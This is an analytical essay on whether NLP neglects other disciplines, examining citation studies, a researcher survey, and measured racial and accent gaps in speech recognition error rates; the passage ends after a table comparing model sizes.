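# The impact of deployed language technologies on society, and the case for drawing on other disciplines to build them

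## The argument and the terms it uses

Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Language technologies are the systems themselves, which recognise, translate, classify or produce speech and text. Examples include dictation software, Google Translate, the filters that search social media for hate speech, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

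Some NLP researchers think their field has built these systems while ignoring what people in other disciplines already knew about language and society. In the closing remarks of *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) write that NLP technologies now affect billions of people "directly and indirectly", and that in numerous instances "adequate thought was not given to the development of those systems". They say better systems need ideas from outside computer science, for example from psychology, social science and linguistics, and call NLP's neglect of that literature "an indictment of the field of NLP".

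They do not name any of the numerous instances. Their study counts citations between academic fields, which can show how much NLP researchers draw on other disciplines but not whether this harmed anyone. Anyone who wants to check the claim has to find the cases elsewhere.

Spelled out, the argument has five steps, and each one needs its own sort of evidence.

1. **Language technologies reach very large populations.** User counts can establish this, though most of them come from the companies themselves and leave out everyone who feels the effects without being a user.
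2. **Some of these systems have caused harm.** A high error rate is not enough here. The evidence has to include a person or group, an injury, and a traceable path from the system's output to the injury.
3. **The harm arose partly because the builders lacked knowledge that an outside discipline had.** An outside discipline is any field other than computer science, in this debate mainly linguistics, psychology and the social sciences. Showing the gap takes a finding older than the system, plus some record of what the builders knew or whom they asked. Companies seldom publish such records. Ignorance also has a rival as an explanation: the builders may have known the risk and gone ahead to save time or money.
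4. **Using that knowledge yields better systems.** This needs a comparison between systems built with the knowledge and without it, ideally in a randomized controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance so that only the condition can explain a difference in outcome.
5. **NLP uses too little of it.** Citation counts can measure how much the field uses. "Too little" also needs a standard, such as the habits of other fields.

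Wahle and colleagues call the fourth claim "well-established", but they cite nothing for it in that passage. The one success from within NLP that they mention elsewhere is the spread of statistical methods in speech processing in the 1980s, led by researchers with a background in electrical engineering. This is a good example of borrowing between fields, but it is weak evidence for the value of psychology or social science. The claim is important because if outside knowledge does not improve systems, users lose nothing when the field neglects it.

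### How many people the systems reach

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced at the end of July 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. On 2 November, Adam Fry, who leads the company's consumer products, said ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the research firm Sacra. The number of people is probably somewhat lower. OpenAI has acknowledged in its own study that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause double counting, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Google's chatbot Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, but many of them must also use ChatGPT, so adding the two figures would count those people twice.

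Translation is used on the same scale. Yao (2026), a Google vice president, writes in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that more than a billion people ask the company for translation help each month. Together they translate around a trillion words, or roughly a thousand each, and the service covers almost 250 languages.

The use of speech recognition is harder to estimate. Fry's figure, again from Sacra, is that 250 million people a week dictate to ChatGPT or talk with it. This is a lower bound because it covers only one company's product and leaves out phone assistants, automatic captions and the voice menus of banks and call centres.

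Given these numbers, "billions" looks about right, even without counting the people affected indirectly. There is no comparable figure for them, because companies count their own users and have little reason to count anyone else.

### Direct and indirect impact

Wahle and colleagues do not define "directly and indirectly." One workable definition is that a direct impact affects people who use a language technology or whose own words it processes, while an indirect impact affects other people.

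The linguist Emily M. Bender developed a more detailed scheme with Alexandra D'Arcy. *Societal Impacts of Language Technology* (Bender, 2024) starts from value sensitive design and sociolinguistics. In value sensitive design, designers list everyone with a stake in a system, find out what those people value, and design to support it. Sociolinguistics is the study of how language varies between social groups and how people judge that variation. Sociolinguists treat variation as the normal state of any language, and they hold that which variety counts as "standard" depends on who holds power, not on any quality of the variety itself.

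In Bender's classification, direct stakeholders include people who choose to use a system, people who have to use it, and the annotators and crowd workers who label data for its developers. Indirect stakeholders are individuals and communities harmed by someone else's use of the system, and people who unknowingly contributed training data.

One of Bender's examples of a direct impact is a caller who must get past a virtual agent to reach the 911 emergency service, but whose dialect or stutter the agent cannot handle. The caller is using the technology without having chosen it. Disease surveillance can have an indirect impact. Some warning systems look for signs of an outbreak in social media posts. If the software that identifies the language of each post does not recognise a community's dialect, the system can miss an outbreak there, leaving residents unwarned, including those who have never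 posted anything.

The two schemes disagree about people whose words someone else puts into a system. In one case, someone put a person's words into a machine translation system, which mistranslated them and led the police to make an arrest. Bender counts the impact on that person as indirect, but it is direct under the definition based on whose words go in. So is the impact on an applicant whose résumé a screening program rejects, or a writer whose post a filter removes. Drawing the line here is useful in practice because a developer can test a system on such people's words before release and see how often it fails them. Tests on input text can't show what happens to people who supplied none, so finding that out requires studying the world around the system.

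### How the debate began

For a long time, almost nobody in NLP wrote about ethics. For *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and one paper that dealt mostly with legal and quality issues of data sets. A search for one word stem will miss some relevant work, but three results is very few for an archive that goes back to the 1960s.

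Hovy, who works in NLP, and Spruit, who works in the ethics of technology, attribute the field's silence on ethics to the material its researchers worked on. Medicine adopted rules for experiments after the Nuremberg trials, and institutional review boards now apply comparable rules to research on human subjects. NLP research did not seem to involve human subjects. Researchers added linguistic analysis to newspaper text, which readers hardly connect with a particular author, or to novels, often long after publication. Nearly all of this text was already public. Nothing the researchers did to it could change its author's life, so review boards had no reason to object.

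Social media removed that distance, because the people who write posts are alive and the results of an NLP application can affect them. Hovy and Spruit add that all language, including the older material, comes from a person in a particular place and situation and carries traces of that person. Researchers had already shown that software could predict authors' characteristics from their text alone.

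The two then describe several ways for NLP to do social damage, with terms that later work has kept using.

*Exclusion* begins with training data that over-represents some groups of speakers, as every collection of text does. Standard training methods assume that all the language a model will process resembles this sample, so the model does worse on language from other groups. Hovy and Spruit cite two studies from 2015 in which NLP models were significantly less accurate for young people and ethnic minorities. They also point out that psychology had already encountered the same problem. Most of its experiments used participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and psychologists had tacitly assumed that the results held for humanity in general, an assumption that Joseph Henrich and colleagues criticised in 2010.

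*Overgeneralization* is a modelling fault in which a system draws a conclusion about a person without a good basis. An email that congratulates someone on retiring at thirty is merely funny, but the same technique, with different training data, can be used to guess religion or sexual orientation, where a mistake may be serious. Hovy and Spruit suggest that developers ask, "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" If so, the system should be able to return no answer, for example when its confidence falls below a threshold.

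*Topic overexposure* comes from what researchers choose to study. People tend to judge things that come easily to mind as more important, an effect the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. If many papers report that a group's language is hard to process, readers may come to think of the group itself as difficult or abnormal. Researchers also give some languages too little attention. In a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure, which developers then needed for many basic tools. English had plenty of resources, so it attracted still more work.

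*Dual use* means that one technique serves both good and bad ends. Analysis of writing style can identify the author of a historical document, but also unmask a political dissident. Methods that detect fake reviews can also help someone write them.

Much of Hovy and Spruit's position paper concerns what might happen. It also offers less support for outside expertise than one might expect, because they think engineers can treat exclusion and overgeneralization with algorithms. One remedy for exclusion is to reduce the over-represented group's share of the training data. An engineer can do that without a sociologist, although somebody still has to know which groups to look for. Bender credits Hovy and Spruit with raising awareness in English-language NLP circles, but also cites a typology of risks that Anaïs Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer and colleagues published in a French journal the same year.

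### Socially aware language technology

By 2024 the complaint had broadened. In *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024) argue that bias, toxic output, lack of trust and unfairness arise largely because NLP treats language as a matter of grammar and vocabulary, and pays too little attention to who is talking to whom, and why. They call what is missing "social awareness".

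They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 set out four maxims that people in conversation normally follow, such as being truthful and relevant. Speakers often break a maxim on purpose and expect the listener to notice. Sarcasm works this way, which helps explain why software that interprets words literally has had trouble detecting it. They also take a list of seven social factors from earlier work by Hovy and Yang: the speaker, the receiver, the relation between them, the context, social norms, culture and ideology, and the goal of the communication.

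In *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2025) arrange the programme in three layers. The innermost is social factors, which should shape tasks and algorithms from the start. The middle layer is interaction between people and systems, including the trust, expectations and differences of power involved. The outermost is implication, which covers effects on society such as stereotypes, misinformation and lost jobs. They end by calling for collaboration across disciplines, and they note that linguists once made a similar mistake by studying language apart from everything else about its speakers, until sociolinguistics and psycholinguistics took speakers into account again.

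"Awareness" has two meanings in these papers. It usually describes the system, which should recognise social cues and respond to them. In the 2024 paper, it is also a quality that the system's designers should have. A company might achieve the first kind by training on more varied data, without consulting any social scientists. The five-step argument is about the second kind, meaning what the designers knew and whom they consulted.

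The two papers' evidence has the same limits as their predecessor's. They cite many problems and propose a common cause, but they do not trace any one failure to specific knowledge that the builders lacked. Their conclusion that large language models are not yet socially aware dates from early 2025 at the latest, and the models they considered are no longer current.

### Four questions for each case

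What the position papers leave undone is detective work on particular systems. For any one system, it comes down to four questions.

1. **What went wrong, and for whom?** The answer should separate users, people whose words the system processed, and people who had nothing to do with it.
2. **What did an outside discipline already know, and when?** The date matters. A study that came out after the launch cannot count against the builders, however obvious its findings look now.
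3. **Did the builders consult that discipline?** They may have read its literature or hired its experts. They may also have asked for advice and then overruled it, which is a different failing from never having asked.
4. **Would consulting it have changed the outcome?** This is the hardest to answer, since nobody can rerun the launch. The best substitute is a later version of the same system, or a similar one, that somebody built or repaired with the missing knowledge. Where a company had the expert advice in hand and the harm followed anyway, ignorance was not the cause, and more reading in psychology or linguistics would not have prevented it.

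## How much NLP research draws on other fields

The last of the five steps, that NLP uses too little outside knowledge, has the most quantitative evidence, most of it from Wahle and colleagues. They took the 76,745 papers in the ACL Anthology as their sample of NLP research and looked them up in a copy of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine whose database held 209 million papers from 1965 to 2022 and the citations between them. This gave them about 3.1 million outgoing citations (from NLP papers to other work) and 1.8 million incoming citations (from other work to NLP papers). Outgoing citations are the better evidence here because they give some indication of what NLP researchers read, while incoming citations show who reads NLP.

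They sorted the citations by subject using Semantic Scholar's classifier, which assigns each paper to one or more of 23 broad fields based on its title and abstract. The classifier is 86% accurate, which is good enough to tell whether most citations go to computer science. The shares for small fields are less reliable, since a modest number of mislabelled computer science papers could make up a good part of a 2% or 3% share.

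### Where the citations go

Computer science receives 81.8% of NLP's outgoing citations. Linguistics gets 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. The computer science share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% by 2020.

Linguistics' share of citations to fields outside computer science fell the most, from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020. By then, those fields together received about 17% of all citations, so linguistics received between 4% and 5%.

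To decide whether these shares are low, Wahle and colleagues compare them with the shares in other fields. For psychology, for example, they calculate the percentage of each of the 23 fields' citations that goes to psychology, average the 23 percentages, and subtract that average from NLP's percentage. The table gives their differences and the averages these imply.

| Field cited | Share of NLP's citations | Average share across 23 fields | Difference in points |
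|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% | 7.9% | +73.9 |
| Linguistics | 7.6% | 1.3% | +6.3 |
| Psychology | 2.6% | 7.6% | −5.0 |

The psychology figure reflects worst on NLP, although the comparison is a little unfair because the average includes psychology itself, and psychologists cite a lot of psychology. But even if psychologists cited only psychology, the other 22 fields would still average about 3.4%, compared with NLP's 2.6%.

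The complaint is harder to sustain for linguistics. It is the smallest of the 23 fields, with about 0.4% of the papers in the database, and few papers outside it cite it, but NLP papers cite it far more than average. Critics of NLP would have to argue that a field whose subject is language should cite linguistics even more, or that NLP used to cite it more than it does now. The numbers support the second claim, but the first is a judgement about what NLP work needs, which citation averages can't settle.

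NLP is a speciality within computer science, and specialities are narrower than the disciplines that contain them, so it would be fairer to compare NLP with computer vision or social psychology than with whole fields. Still, in the same data, only about 40% of citations in computer science papers are to other computer science papers, so NLP papers cite computer science roughly twice as heavily as computer science papers in general do.

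NLP researchers have also come to cite each other much more. In 1980, one in 20 citations in NLP papers went to other NLP papers. That share rose to one in five by 2000 and two in five by 2020. Wahle and colleagues treat this as growing insularity, but they also report that NLP cited itself less than the average field did until 2022, when it reached the average.

Machine translation is the NLP subfield that cites itself the most, with 65.7% of its citations going to other machine translation papers. The equivalent figure for work on ethics is 6.1%. In 1996, research on dialogue systems, the area closest to today's chatbots, cited a more varied set of fields than the rest of NLP. By 2018 its citations were less varied than the NLP average, and they still were in 2022.

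Before 2000, highly cited NLP papers generally drew on a wider range of fields than rarely cited ones, but in the 2010s the reverse was true. This could influence the next generation of researchers, because students learn from famous papers what a paper should look like.

### The diversity index and its puzzling numbers

Wahle and colleagues sum up the spread of citations in a single score, the Citation Field Diversity Index (CFDI). It is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

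CFDI = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₃²)

Here p₁ is the fraction of citations that goes to the first field, p₂ the fraction that goes to the second, and so on. The score is 0 if every citation goes to one field, and it approaches 1 as the citations spread out evenly. It can also be read as the probability that two randomly chosen citations go to different fields.

In 1990, 54% of NLP's citations went to computer science. If the rest had been split 30%, 10% and 6% among three other fields, the squares of the shares would be 0.2916, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.0036. They add up to about 0.40, so the index, which is one minus that sum, would be about 0.60. If computer science instead took 80% and the others 10%, 5% and 5%, the squares would add up to 0.655 and the index would drop to about 0.35. Squaring gives the largest share the most weight, so in practice NLP's score mainly measures how dominant computer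 science is.

According to the paper's abstract, NLP's cross-field engagement on this index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The matching figures in the body are for citations to NLP papers, although most readers would take the abstract to be describing the literature NLP researchers cite. The index for these incoming citations fell from 0.59 in 1980 to 0.42, and then to 0.31 during the 2010s. The index for outgoing citations fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, which implies a drop from roughly 0.60 to 0.42. If the body is right, the range of fields citing NLP has narrowed more than the range NLP researchers cite.

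The outgoing index does not match the outgoing shares. If 83% of citations went to computer science in 2020, that share alone contributes 0.69 to the sum of squares, so the index cannot be higher than 0.31 however evenly the remaining 17% is spread, but the reported value is 0.42. The index for the whole period has the same problem. Wahle and colleagues report 0.57, but their shares give about 0.32. They do not explain the gap. They may have averaged over years, which would give the small early years as much weight as the large recent ones, but this could not account for the mismatch in a single year.

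The rise in the computer science share from 54% to 83% must have lowered NLP's outgoing diversity index, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The paper's text gives 0.18, while recalculating from the shares probably gives a figure closer to 0.3. The shares are easier to interpret and better to quote. Over the same four decades, NLP's index fell while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

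### From citations to engagement

The step from "NLP papers cite little psychology" to "NLP researchers ignore psychology" needs more support than the counts can give.

The growth of NLP complicates comparisons over time, because a field that produces more papers has more of its own work to cite, and nearly all of that work counts as computer science. A rough correction is to exclude citations from one NLP paper to another. If about 12% of citations stayed inside NLP in 1990 and 40% did in 2020, the computer science share of the remainder rose from around 48% to around 72%. Growth in self-citation therefore explains only a small part of the shift. Wahle and colleagues also suggest that an author may cite a recent NLP paper that itself cites the linguists. The correction does not capture this effect, in which the outside idea is still in use but its origin is missing from the reference list.

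A field's share of citations can also fall while the number of citations to it rises. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, counts about 975 papers at the field's main family of conferences in 2015 and over 8,700 in 2025. If the share going to linguistics halved during a ninefold increase like this, NLP researchers would still cite linguistics more than four times as often as before, assuming reference lists stayed the same length.

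The ACL Anthology also leaves out a lot of work. Jurgens used a language model to identify 63,132 papers on NLP topics at 23 venues between 2010 and 2026. About a quarter of them appeared at general machine learning or AI conferences, including the papers on GPT-3 and on InstructGPT, the method OpenAI used to make its models follow instructions. The missing papers could bias the result either way. Work at machine learning conferences may well cite even less linguistics, but the Anthology also lacks NLP research published in linguistics or psychology journals, where outside influence is probably greatest.

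Psychology may be an exception to the decline. Its share of citations to fields outside computer science rose steeply, and Wahle and colleagues think this is probably because more NLP applications use psychological models of behaviour, emotion and well-being. But citations to fields outside computer science fell from about 46% of all citations to 17%, so psychology's share of them would have had to grow 2.7 times to keep its share of all citations steady. They do not report whether it did. Researchers certainly do draw on psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* (2025) examines 1,006 papers on large language models from leading AI conferences and journals between 2023 and 2025, which together cite 2,544 psychology publications.

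In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026) tried to measure how much authors use the work they cite from other fields, looking at 2,031 papers that combine NLP with social science. Two researchers read 100 pairs of a paper and a work it cited, and rated on a five-point scale how deeply the paper engaged with that work. A statistical model then learned to predict the ratings from where each citation appeared and what it was for, such as supporting a claim, defining a term or supplying a method. A paper engages deeply, for example, if it cites evidence that people with depression use pronouns differently and therefore keeps pronouns in its analysis, when standard practice is to discard them as uninformative.

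Citations like that are rare. Of nearly 35,000 pairs, 64.1% were at the lowest level of engagement and only about 2.3% were at the top two. Authors also engaged more deeply with work from their own discipline. They tended to take methods from that work, and more often used outside work to back up a claim or define a term.

These results come from the area of NLP with the most reason to take social science seriously, so the rest of the field probably does no better. They are limited by the model, which assigns the exact rating only 56% of the time, although it is usually off by less than a level. Sudharsan and colleagues also count linguistics as part of NLP, so their comparison of inside and outside work cannot measure how well NLP researchers use linguistics. Most citations of every kind are shallow, so a shallow citation to a psychologist does not suggest particular disrespect for psychology.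 Raw citation counts therefore overstate how much outside work shapes NLP papers, just as they overstate the influence of other NLP papers.

Citations in NLP papers don't measure how much the people who build products draw on other fields. A company can employ linguists without publishing their advice, or its researchers can cite psychology in a paper that the product team never reads.

### What the researchers themselves want

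NLP researchers mostly agree with the criticism. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would. One statement was that NLP researchers should put more priority on insights and methods from relevant fields, such as sociolinguistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction.

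Of those who took a side, 82% agreed. Respondents guessed 53% on average, and only 11% expected agreement to be as high as it was. Many people who wanted more interdisciplinary work evidently thought far fewer people shared their view than actually did. That could discourage them from doing such work, especially if they expect hostile reviewers.

The sample was not very representative. It covered 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at NLP venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans were over-represented, Asian researchers were badly under-represented, and respondents most often heard of the survey through Twitter. Academics made up 73% of respondents, and 85% of them agreed, compared with 68% of respondents in industry. The industry figure is more relevant to deployed systems, and it is still a clear majority.

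It is easy to agree with such a statement. Michael and colleagues ask why there isn't more of this work if so many people want it, and suggest that the answers may be partly wishful thinking. Respondents doubted that larger models would solve everything and hoped that other sciences would supply what was missing, but perhaps few of them knew how to get useful results that way. If so, the field lacks skill in using other disciplines more than it lacks respect for them, and telling researchers to cite more widely will not help much.

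EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, made at least a gesture toward other disciplines in 2025 by including "Interdisciplinary Recontextualization of NLP" in its special theme. According to ACL's *EMNLP 2025* (2025), a call for input on a panel, the goal was to raise awareness of "how advances in NLP can impact other fields". This is about NLP's influence on other fields, whereas the complaint was about how much NLP draws on them.

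### What has changed since 2022

The citation data end in 2022, so they miss the years in which large language models came to dominate NLP. A follow-up study, *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Lima Ruas and colleagues, 2025), measures how old the cited work is, not which field it comes from.

NLP researchers are publishing a larger share of their work at general machine learning conferences. Jurgens followed 4,181 established NLP authors and found that the share of their papers at NLP venues fell from about 80% before 2020 to 63% by 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Newcomers are also shifting. Among those who published their first NLP paper as lead author in 2019, 5% placed most of their first three such papers at machine learning conferences, compared with 21% of those who started in 2024.

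Publishing at machine learning conferences may bring NLP researchers more citations. When Jurgens matched papers at these conferences with similar ones at NLP venues, the machine learning papers had about 75% more citations. The gap was about 118% when he compared papers by the same author. He does not claim that the choice of conference causes the difference, but an ambitious student could easily conclude that it does.

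The gain at machine learning conferences is weak evidence that NLP researchers have changed what they read, even though it looks like the field is drifting further into computer science. By one of Jurgens's breakdowns, 58% of that gain came from authors sending the same kinds of paper to a different venue. A paper on dialect can cite just as many sociolinguists at NeurIPS as at an NLP conference.

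For the SciTraj study, *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,559 papers from NLP, machine learning and computer vision venues between 2015 and 2024. Most of their analysis uses links that software inferred from the papers' text, but they checked it against 138,049 real citations between papers in the collection. For 2022 to 2024, NLP papers cited other NLP papers about twice as often as they would have if authors had chosen citations without regard to community. NLP papers cited vision papers at 6% of the expected rate, and machine learning papers cited NLP papers at 38% of the expected rate.

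So NLP seems fairly closed even to neighbouring fields in computer science. But the study sorts papers by venue, and its machine learning group contains only NeurIPS papers, so a language-model paper at NeurIPS counts as machine learning. The migration Jurgens describes makes this sorting less reliable every year.

*Adapting to LLMs* (2025), by contrast, found that a classifier labelled more of researchers' work transdisciplinary after they started using large language models than before. The proportion rose from 0.19 to 0.29 among researchers the study treats as insiders, and from 0.15 to 0.32 among outsiders. Language models may be bringing other disciplines into contact with NLP even though NLP papers still cite a narrow range of fields. However, people from other fields who use the models are not necessarily advising those who build them.

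Neither Jurgens nor SciTraj repeats the original measurement, so neither can show whether NLP papers now cite linguistics and psychology more or less than they did in 2022. Jurgens tracks where papers appear, and SciTraj includes no linguistics or psychology venues. A new count would also have to include papers outside the ACL Anthology, because a growing part of the field no longer publishes there.

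## Speech recognition that mishears some speakers more than others

Linguists had described African American English in detail long before phones had voice assistants. It is a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Many, but not all, Black Americans speak it, and those who do vary a lot in how much they use it.

### How sound becomes text

The acoustic part of a speech recogniser works out which speech sounds a recording contains, and developers train it on audio that people have transcribed. Its language model estimates which words are likely to follow each other, and usually learns this from text. Many people in the western United States pronounce "caught" and "cot" alike, so the recogniser can't tell from sound alone which word they said, but its language model will rate "she caught the ball" as far more likely than "she cot the ball".

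Both parts can cause errors for speakers of a dialect. If the training audio includes few people who leave the last consonant off "test", the system may write "Tess". If the training text includes little dialect grammar, the system may write a standard sentence instead of the one the person said.

The division is less clear in recent systems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs. One maps audio straight to letters and has no language model. Another, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, learns a language model as a by-product of training on transcribed audio. The newest passes the processed sound to a large language model. This makes the text-trained part much stronger, which raises the worry that it will override the audio when people don't talk like the text it was trained on.

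### Counting the errors

The standard measure is word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Suppose someone says "He be working at the store on Sundays" and the system writes "He working at the store on Sunday". The system has deleted "be" and substituted "Sunday" for "Sundays", which is two errors in eight words, a word error rate of 25%.

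The percentage doesn't measure how the errors changed the meaning. In African American English, this "be" marks a habit, so the speaker said that the man regularly works there on Sundays, but the transcript seems to be about one particular Sunday. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) used over 100 hours of speech to test how Google's system and DeepSpeech handled this habitual "be", and showed that it was a weakness for them.

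Word error rate can also make a transcript look worse than it is. In an example from *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024), a speaker stumbles and says "on the on the rise". A system that writes "on the rise" has made two errors in five words, or 40%, even though the missing words add nothing useful.

### What linguists had already documented

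William Labov and Walt Wolfram were publishing detailed studies of African American English by around 1970. John Rickford published a list of its features in 1999, and Erik Thomas reviewed research on its sounds in 2007, four years before Apple put Siri on the iPhone. These are some of the features they and others described:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| No form of "be" | "he a pastor" |
| Habitual "be" | "he be working" |
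| "Done" for a completed change | "it done changed" |
| Simpler consonant groups at the end of a word | "test" sounds like "tess" |
| "Th" pronounced as "d" | "this" sounds like "dis" |
| Weakened "r" after a vowel | "car" sounds like "cah" |
| "I" and "e" merged before "n" | "pin" and "pen" sound alike |

Several of these features also occur in other dialects, especially in the American South. The features follow rules. Labov found, for example, that speakers can leave out "is" roughly where standard English allows a contraction. They can say "he a pastor" because standard English allows "he's a pastor", but they don't shorten "that's what he is" to "that's what he", because standard English doesn't allow "that's what he's". As Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, linguists spent decades arguing that the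 dialect has rules, against the belief that it is just bad English.

Engineers can use this literature as a list of things to test. A speech team could have used it to identify the sounds and sentences its system was likely to get wrong before any customer tried the system.

### The 2020 test of five companies

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the best-known measurement, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The companies have updated their systems many times since, so the results describe older versions. The team, which included Rickford and other linguists, used interviews that sociolinguists had recorded for other purposes. The 73 Black speakers came from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County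 in California. The team took 2,141 clips from each group, 19.8 hours in total, matched on the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip.

The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems made more errors with Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. The error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%.

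A linguist then counted dialect features in 150 of the Black speakers' clips. Princeville speakers used the most and Rochester speakers the fewest. Error rates followed the same order, with medians of 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester. The Rochester figure is close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that the errors come from how the systems handle dialect, and that they transcribe Black speakers who use few of these features about as accurately as white speakers.

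To find out which part of the systems was failing, Koenecke and colleagues looked for short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word, such as "and my mother was a". They found 206. On these, the five systems averaged about 19% errors for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The paper describes the gap as equally large on identical phrases. That is true of the ratio between the error rates, but the difference shrank from about 16 percentage points to about 10. Since the words were the same, grammar and vocabulary can't explain the remaining difference. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to the acoustic models, which they think were probably trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

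"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" is less convincing when it argues that language models aren't to blame. The companies' own models weren't available, so the study used public ones such as GPT-2. The Black speakers' clips were easier for these models to predict on average, but partly because they contained fewer different words. GPT-2 did much worse on individual dialect sentences. Its perplexity, roughly the number of continuations it treats as reasonable, was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". Grammar probably contributed little to the overall error rate, because the average clip had only 0.5 dialect features of grammar, compared with 3.5 of pronunciation, but losing a grammatical feature can still change what a sentence means.

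### The objection about recording quality

The interviews with Black speakers come from a collection that several teams recorded over many years with different equipment. Li and colleagues suspected that the equipment caused some of the errors that seemed to come from dialect. In Princeville, the interviewers had used cassette tapes.

Whisper's error rate on the collection's Princeville recordings was 56%, about double its rate for two sites in Georgia. Its error rate was only 29% on 316 utterances from a professionally recorded documentary in which Princeville residents answer similar questions.

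Such a big difference within one town makes the Princeville results hard to trust. The tapes may not have caused all of it, since people may speak more carefully for a film crew, and 316 utterances is a small sample. The study also had no white speakers, so it can't show how much of the racial gap comes from bad audio.

The 2020 result still holds, in a weaker form. Of its five sites, only Princeville had tape recordings. The Washington interviews were digital, and their median error rate was still 31%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two California sites. Leaving out Princeville and weighting the remaining medians by number of speakers gives a comparison of very roughly 28% to 16%. The supporting arguments are weakened more. Princeville had both the most dialect features and the worst audio, so including it exaggerates the link between dialect and errors. The identical phrases came from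 the same recordings, so comparing them controlled for wording but not for sound quality.

Geography was also a problem, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided both problems by using recordings of consistent quality from a single region, the Pacific Northwest. They tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems on recordings of 16 people reading words in the frame "write ___ today". The average error rate was 15% for the four white speakers, 20% for the four Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicano speakers. IBM's system had the same error rate, 21%, for Black and white speakers.

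Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowel differences, such as keeping "caught" and "cot" distinct when the system treats them as merged, but their counts are too small to support that. In Apple's transcripts, this distinction coincided with six errors for Black speakers and five for white speakers, out of more than a thousand errors in each group. The study suggests that a gap remains when the recordings are comparable, but four people per group are too few to establish its size or cause.

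### Will larger models close the gap?

The evidence so far is mixed on whether larger models trained on more data will eventually learn every accent. Many engineers would argue that they will, and that solving the problem therefore doesn't require linguists.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava et al., 2026) tests 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. For each dataset, it measures the gap in error rate between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate, and checks whether the gap shrank with newer systems. The gap shrank reliably on only two datasets. On one, which covers accents of the British Isles, it grew again with the latest releases. On the other, even the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points.

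Progress for these accents was also erratic. On one set of simple sentences, the error rate for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the earlier Whisper model. Metzger and colleagues think this happens because developers rarely check how their models handle different accents. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports covered accent diversity at all. Developers can therefore release a model without noticing that it has become worse at Nkore-accented English, although they would notice the same problem for standard American speakers.

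The study tests whether newer systems are better, which isn't quite the same as testing whether scale works. MMS, for example, was built to cover more than a thousand languages, not to improve on Whisper. With only 16 systems, a trend also has to be fairly strong to be statistically significant, so some of the six other gaps may have been narrowing slowly. The datasets mostly contain second-language and regional accents, and they include no African American English.

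The benchmark by Ginjala and colleagues, from April 2026, fills that last hole. It includes about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences aloud. These are the error rates for Black and white speakers, with model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training:

| Model | Parameters | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
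| Wav2Vec2-large | 317 million | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 |
| Whisper-small | 244 million | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 |
| Whisper-medium | 764 million | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 billion | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 |
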